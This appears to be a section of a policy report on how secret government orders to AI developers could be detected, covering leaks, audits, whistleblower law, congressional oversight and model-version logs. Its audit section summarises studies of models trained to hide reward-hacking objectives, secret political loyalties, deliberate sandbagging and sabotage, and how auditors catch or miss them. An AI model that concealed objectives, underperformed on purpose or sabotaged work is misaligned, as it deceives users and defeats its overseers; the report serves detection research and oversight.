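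In all three gagged cases, the public first learned the important facts from people who were not supposed to reveal them. Official confirmation came later, if at all. Governments sometimes declassify orders without a leak. For example, the FISA Court of Review published an edited version of its Yahoo opinion in 2009, but that version did not name the company.

The Anthropic cases became public within days because the company objected and was free to speak, and because Trump and Hegseth wanted the public to know about the designation. The cases are good evidence that at least one AI developer will resist the government openly when the law allows it. Anthropic did not have to break the law to publish, so its conduct is weak evidence of what a developer would do if the law required secrecy.

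### Why the known cases cannot show how many stayed hidden

Three known cases of secret orders might be most of the important ones or a tiny fraction. They would suggest about six cases in total if half of all such cases eventually came out, but about 300 if one in a hundred did. Nobody can tell which estimate is closer from the known cases alone, because the calculation also requires the number that stayed secret.

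The known cases are also unusually large. PRISM involved nine companies, Yahoo searched the mail of all its users, and the first notice to Apple reportedly applied worldwide. Large operations need more people, any of whom might talk, and are more likely to alarm someone enough to risk prosecution. An order for one person's chatbot conversations might involve only a lawyer and an engineer who both think it is reasonable.

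The lack of a leak is useful evidence against a huge secret programme but very weak evidence against a small one, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that, three years ago, the government secretly ordered an AI developer to search every user's conversations. If such an order had a 70% chance of leaking by now, the lack of a leak should lower the analyst's estimate to about 3%. If the suspected order instead concerned a single user and had only a 5% chance of leaking, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%.

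Even for huge programmes, a few years without a leak may not be enough to rule out a secret order. PRISM stayed secret for almost six years even though many government and company employees knew about at least part of it. Chatbots have been in wide use only since the end of 2022, and an order from 2024 that took as long to emerge as Microsoft's part in PRISM would not become public until around 2030. Any list made today will miss recent orders that are slow to leak, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

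Public disputes may also become rarer over the next few years, because other developers have seen how much resisting can cost. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone if the government's measures came back into force.

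## What audits, employees and overseers could detect

Of the six demands, only a demand to change the model leaves evidence in the model itself, so a good enough auditor might find the change even if nobody leaks it. Researchers test how good auditors are by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking people or AI systems to find it without telling them what it is.

### Experiments with planted behaviour

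Anthropic ran the best-known of these experiments. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates its answers during training. They gave it documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and taught it to exploit the quirks and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and failed.

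One team's failure is weak evidence that the other teams succeeded because of their access. But the successful teams searched the training data and used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a customer can do neither. The result also fits the later experiment on secret loyalties, in which researchers who studied only the models' behaviour mostly failed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable by using an AI investigator instead of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned each model, made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best extra tool,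 which used a second model to write many text fragments for the suspect model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22%.

Allowing ten guesses is generous, because people would not believe an auditor who publicly made ten accusations, nine of them false. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current frontier model would probably do better.

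Another approach is to make the model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using hundreds of models whose planted behaviours they knew. When attached to an unfamiliar model, it often made the model report what it had learned, and the AuditBench investigator's success rate rose to 59%. With the add-on, a copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 experiment reported 16 of the 52 quirks, compared with two without it, but never stated the objective behind them. An auditor of a secretly loyal model might similarly discover several odd favours without finding out whom the model is loyal to.

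These self-reports can also be wrong. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found settings where the add-on almost never reported the true behaviour and described a false one more than 95% of the time. The paper's own method improves coverage by training a separate add-on for each model from that model's fine-tuning data, which an outsider would have to get from the developer.

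*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test for a behaviour without knowing what triggers it. The researchers trained a model further on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small share of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already had the behaviour picked it up much more readily than one that did not. For example, the open model Qwen3.6 sometimes pretends to have run code. With 5% of its numbers free to change, it showed 64% as much of this behaviour as it did with all of them free. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the model was not known to have.

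The method also separated seven AuditBench models from a clean one, although the model loyal to Russia was not among the seven. Auditors have to guess the behaviour in advance, which matters less if they have a specific worry, such as loyalty to the sitting president. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

AuditBench included no innocent models, so it can't show how often an auditor would accuse one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified only one correctly and accused all three innocent models. Once it could also train the models, the team classified two correctly.

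Anthropic's own auditors did better on an easier test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage the company's work. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the agent caught only one of the three saboteurs, because its summaries lost the incriminating conversations among thousands of others. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, but a developer that changed its model under a secret order probably would train it to do so.

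Ordinary users sometimes notice behavior that auditors have not looked for. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This matches what users of xAI's Grok 4 reported in July 2025. The product displayed its searches, so they could see it looking up Elon Musk's opinions.

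### What an audit needs

The most successful auditors had the model's weights, its training data, or permission to train it further. Outsiders rarely get these. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that in October 2025, when testing unreleased models, outside auditors could generally only send prompts.

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of what training data they used and where it came from. An auditor could then ask why somebody added a batch of documents two weeks before release.

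The auditor also has to test the version that people use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a developer has many models at once, including versions for particular government agencies and copies moved to a customer's data centre. An auditor who clears the public chatbot may never see these. Even a single product can change from one day to the next, or send some users to a different model.

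Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second adds internal documents, staff interviews and statistical checks that the audited model matches the deployed one. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception, which matters because a developer under a gag order would have to withhold information from its auditors. The third level tries to address deception, and the fourth would rule out any deception that mattered, but neither is feasible yet.

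An auditor who found a hidden behaviour would still not know who had ordered it, if anyone had. It might be an accident of training, as might the flawed code that DeepSeek's model wrote for a Tibetan control system.

Auditing a model cannot reveal its misuse if the model has not been altered. Suppose an agency runs the standard model on its own servers and uses it to compile files on people who attended a protest. The weights are identical to the public version, so no test would find signs of tampering. The evidence is in the agency's prompts, the model's answers and the files, so somebody would need to read the agency's records to find it.

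### Who inside a company would know

The number of people who must know about an order depends on what the government wants.

| Demand | Who would probably have to know |
|---|---|
| User records | A lawyer and the person who retrieves the records |
| User conversations | A lawyer and an engineer who sets up the copying |
| Priority access to a model | Contract staff, the managers who allocate computing capacity, and perhaps the cloud host |
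| Access without the developer's usage limits | Senior managers, contract lawyers, and the engineers who remove filters |
| A changed model | Senior managers, and the engineers who prepare the data, train the model and test it |
| Withholding a model from others | Sales staff, the engineers who block accounts, and the customers |

If a state secretly ordered an AI developer to change a model, customers could not see the change for themselves. The employees who carried out the order would be the largest group that knew about it. They would also be the most likely to object, since many people join AI developers' safety teams to prevent such changes.

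A gag or a security clearance bars people who know of an order from revealing it, but doesn't bind colleagues who were never told about it. If one of those colleagues, such as a safety researcher, notices that a new model writes oddly insecure code for some users, only an ordinary confidentiality agreement with the company restricts what the researcher may say. Yahoo's security team was in a similar position when it discovered the email scanner.

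### Which reports the law protects

An employee who knows of a classified programme and thinks it is illegal can report it to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside a government department. Under the main procedure for intelligence work, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. Employees can also contact the committees directly if they first notify the agency through the inspector general and follow the agency's instructions for protecting secrets.

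The procedure is open to staff of the intelligence agencies and their contractors. An OpenAI engineer working on an intelligence agency contract would probably qualify. An engineer whose company had only received a surveillance directive might not, because a company that obeys an order is not obviously a contractor. If a company receives a national security letter with a gag, the people it may tell include lawyers but not inspectors general or members of Congress. An employee bound by the gag should therefore see a lawyer before doing anything else.

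Inspectors general have caught serious abuse. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had understated to Congress its use of national security letters, and had obtained phone records with more than 700 emergency letters that the statute did not authorise. The inspector general discovered this through an audit that Congress had ordered, not through a company's complaint. But inspectors general keep their jobs only while the president tolerates them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the one at the Pentagon.

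Newer AI whistleblower laws do little to help employees expose secret orders. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety employees of frontier developers when they report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, according to CalMatters, and send them monthly updates, according to National Law Review.

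SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A model that quietly favoured a president might never meet the threshold, and an employee who reported a government programme would have to show that it was unlawful. The employee might have a better argument if a secret change to the model made the company's published safety statements false, because the act forbids materially misleading statements. But a state law can't authorise anyone to give classified information to California's attorney general.

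The federal bill is broader but has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it in May 2025, and by June 2026 the Senate had only sent it to a committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect employees who tell regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress about a breach of federal law involving AI or a failure to address a serious danger. An employee sacked for reporting could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

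But the bill protects only a "lawful act" and has no clause on classified information or gags, so it probably wouldn't cover an employee who broke a gag to tell a senator. It also restrains only employers, so prosecutors could still bring a criminal charge. The bill would do much more for the safety researcher who noticed the insecure code, because that researcher learned nothing in confidence from the government. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill could still leave out evaluators whom developers hire to test their models. These evaluators are among the people best placed to notice a change.

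### What American overseers learn

The FISA Court generally hears only from the government, but its rules offer some protection against a disguised demand. Before the government uses a new surveillance technique, it must send the judges a memorandum explaining how the technique works and what legal issues it raises. A plan to give a suspect a modified chatbot would almost certainly count as new. The government must also correct any false statement it makes to the court.

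In novel cases, the court appoints outside advisers with security clearances. Under the statute, they should have expertise in fields such as privacy, intelligence gathering and communications technology. AI isn't listed, but the court can choose people with any other useful technical knowledge. An adviser who has trained models could tell the judges whether a proposed change might affect other users. However, advisers see only the cases the court gives them, and orders under the Defense Production Act never go before the court.

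The congressional intelligence committees have a wider view. By law, the president must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the government must give them and the judiciary committees copies of significant FISA Court opinions. Neither duty is specific to AI. Officials decide what is significant, and they could report an order to a developer as routine surveillance.

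The law on covert action would probably require more if an agency secretly used a chatbot to sabotage foreign engineers' work. It covers attempts to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each covert action in a written finding that states whether an outside party will play a significant part. The congressional intelligence committees must receive the finding, normally before the operation begins, though in extraordinary cases the president can restrict it to eight congressional leaders. The same law prohibits covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. An agency could try to avoid these rules by calling the operation traditional military activity or intelligence collection, which the law exempts.

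The public may not find out what the committees learn. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not explain what he meant, and the public found out from Snowden's documents two years later. Members have constitutional immunity for what they say in Congress, but a member who revealed a secret programme there could lose access to further secrets.

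The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files and publish what it finds, but it barely functions at present. It needs three members to conduct oversight business, and in April 2026 only one of its five seats was filled, by Beth Williams, a Republican. President Trump had removed the board's three Democrats in January 2025. A trial judge ruled two of the dismissals illegal, as reported in Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but neither of those two members was on the board in April 2026.

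The board's staff can still publish reports. That month they published one that praised Section 702 and suggested that FBI agents might be searching the data for Americans too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes civil liberties advocates who dismissed the report as the work of one member. The staff may be right about the searches, but the finding would have been easier to trust from a board with members from both parties. The law also limits the board to reviewing action against terrorism, so it might have no authority over a model that the government altered for another reason. No law requires officials to tell the board about orders to AI developers.

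### Oversight in China

China has no public equivalent of these bodies. No court there is known to approve intelligence demands on companies, and the national legislature has no intelligence committee.

China's Communist Party polices the security services through its discipline commission. Ma Jian, a former vice-minister of state security, received a life sentence for bribery and other crimes in 2018 after the commission investigated him. So the commission might well catch an official who used a developer's model for private gain, but because it answers to the party leadership, it would be unlikely to punish one who used the model as the leadership wished.

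### Public logs of model versions

Several researchers have proposed ways for outsiders to check which model they are using. A developer would publish a hash of each model, a short code computed from its weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a scheme in which auditors pose as ordinary users and then demand proof that the answers they received came from the published model. The paper mainly addresses companies that cheat to save money. Random checks would be much less effective against an order targeting specific users. If a developer gave an altered model to 40 of its 100 million users, an auditor with 1,000 randomly chosen accounts would have about a 0.04% chance of including any of those 40.

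*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses secure hardware to give each user evidence linking an answer to a particular model and that model's audit results. A targeted user could then notice if a different model had been substituted. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) would extend this evidence to filters and other settings, because a developer can alter answers without changing the model's weights. It also proposes that independent reviewers compare those settings with the company's declared policy.

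These systems would help expose a changed model, particularly one that the developer gave only to certain users. They would not detect the copying of conversations, so ordinary surveillance could stay secret. The government would mainly lose the ability to give a terrorist suspect a modified chatbot without alerting him. Officials could reasonably ask for an exemption that a judge must approve. That would preserve the legitimate use, but people would then have to trust the secret court in the cases where they most wanted a check.

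A log is also less informative about changes that go to every user. Developers update their models often, and a new hash doesn't show whether an update was routine or made the model loyal to a president. Users would still need an auditor to examine the new version.

### Cleared auditors

Independent auditors with security clearances could examine models on classified networks and, if the law allowed it, the agencies' prompts. They could look for altered models, access without usage limits, and misuse of unaltered models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office (2026), includes independent audits of frontier developers. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026) describes these audits as mandatory, though nobody had formally introduced the bill by early June. Mandatory audits would not by themselves give auditors access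 to classified work.

One objection to clearing auditors is that more people would know the government's secrets, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit one of them. Supporters can answer that thousands of employees at private contractors already hold clearances, so a few auditors would add little to the risk. A stronger objection is that the auditors might not be independent. The executive branch grants clearances and decides who needs to know what, as Twitter's lawyer discovered, so it could exclude an auditor who asked awkward questions. Congress could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors itself and having them report to its committees, but the public would still learn only what the government agreed to declassify.

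### Notice to Congress

Congress could also require officials to notify its committees whenever they compel an AI developer to do something. Of the main proposals, only this one could cover all six kinds of demand. It would be most useful for rated orders and changes to a model, since existing reports on surveillance don't show what kind of help a company gave.

Notifying the committees would do very little harm to legitimate secrecy, because they already handle more sensitive material. Officials might object that separate notices for every routine request would overwhelm the committees and increase the risk of leaks. A sensible rule could leave routine requests for user data in the existing totals and require prompt notice only if the government wanted a developer to alter a model, withhold it or remove its limits. Such notices would probably be few, so each might get some attention.

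The rule would depend on officials' honesty and on the committees' willingness to act. If the president's party controlled both houses, its members might not want to investigate. But minority members would at least know that the order existed, and so would whoever won the next election.

### Expiry dates on gags

Congress could make each gag on a national security letter end after a fixed period, such as two years, unless a judge renewed it. The company could then tell the customer and publish the letter, as Google and others have done after the FBI lifted a gag. This would mostly expose demands for user records. A similar limit on FISA secrecy would expose demands for conversations.

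The FBI can fairly object that counter-intelligence cases sometimes last for decades, and that a spy who learns of an old letter may work out how investigators found him. Allowing a judge to renew the gag would meet most of this objection, though it would add paperwork. Since 2017, the Justice Department has generally limited the gags it seeks in ordinary criminal cases to a year, and its investigations have not obviously collapsed.

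Expiry dates on gag orders would reveal abuse too late to stop it. An altered model might have influenced an election long before the gag ended. Expiry dates also would not affect classification, so an order that officials had classified could remain secret for 25 years or more.

### Tools for overseers

In August 2026, OpenAI began its own initiative, under which it plans to give government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over the following year. It will also help them test tools for reviewing records of decisions officials made with AI, including what the officials typed, what the model answered and which other software the model used.

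Only this proposal is designed for the misuse of an unaltered model on a government's own systems. A reviewer could look for breaches of the limits in OpenAI's Pentagon contract. These limits forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). Reviewers would benefit from the help, because a few lawyers can't read millions of prompts by hand. The privacy board PCLOB reported in its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it used no AI of the kind federal policy covers and did not expect to.

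The initiative would do almost no harm to legitimate secrecy, because only authorised officials would receive the evidence and findings. For the same reason, it would not inform the public directly. Critics could also object that OpenAI would be equipping the people who judge how governments use its product. OpenAI answers that the oversight bodies would control the evidence and that the tools would work with other developers' models where feasible. That is a reasonable safeguard, but the tools can find only what an agency has recorded and agreed to hand over. They would also examine only how officials use AI, not what a government had secretly ordered OpenAI itself to do.
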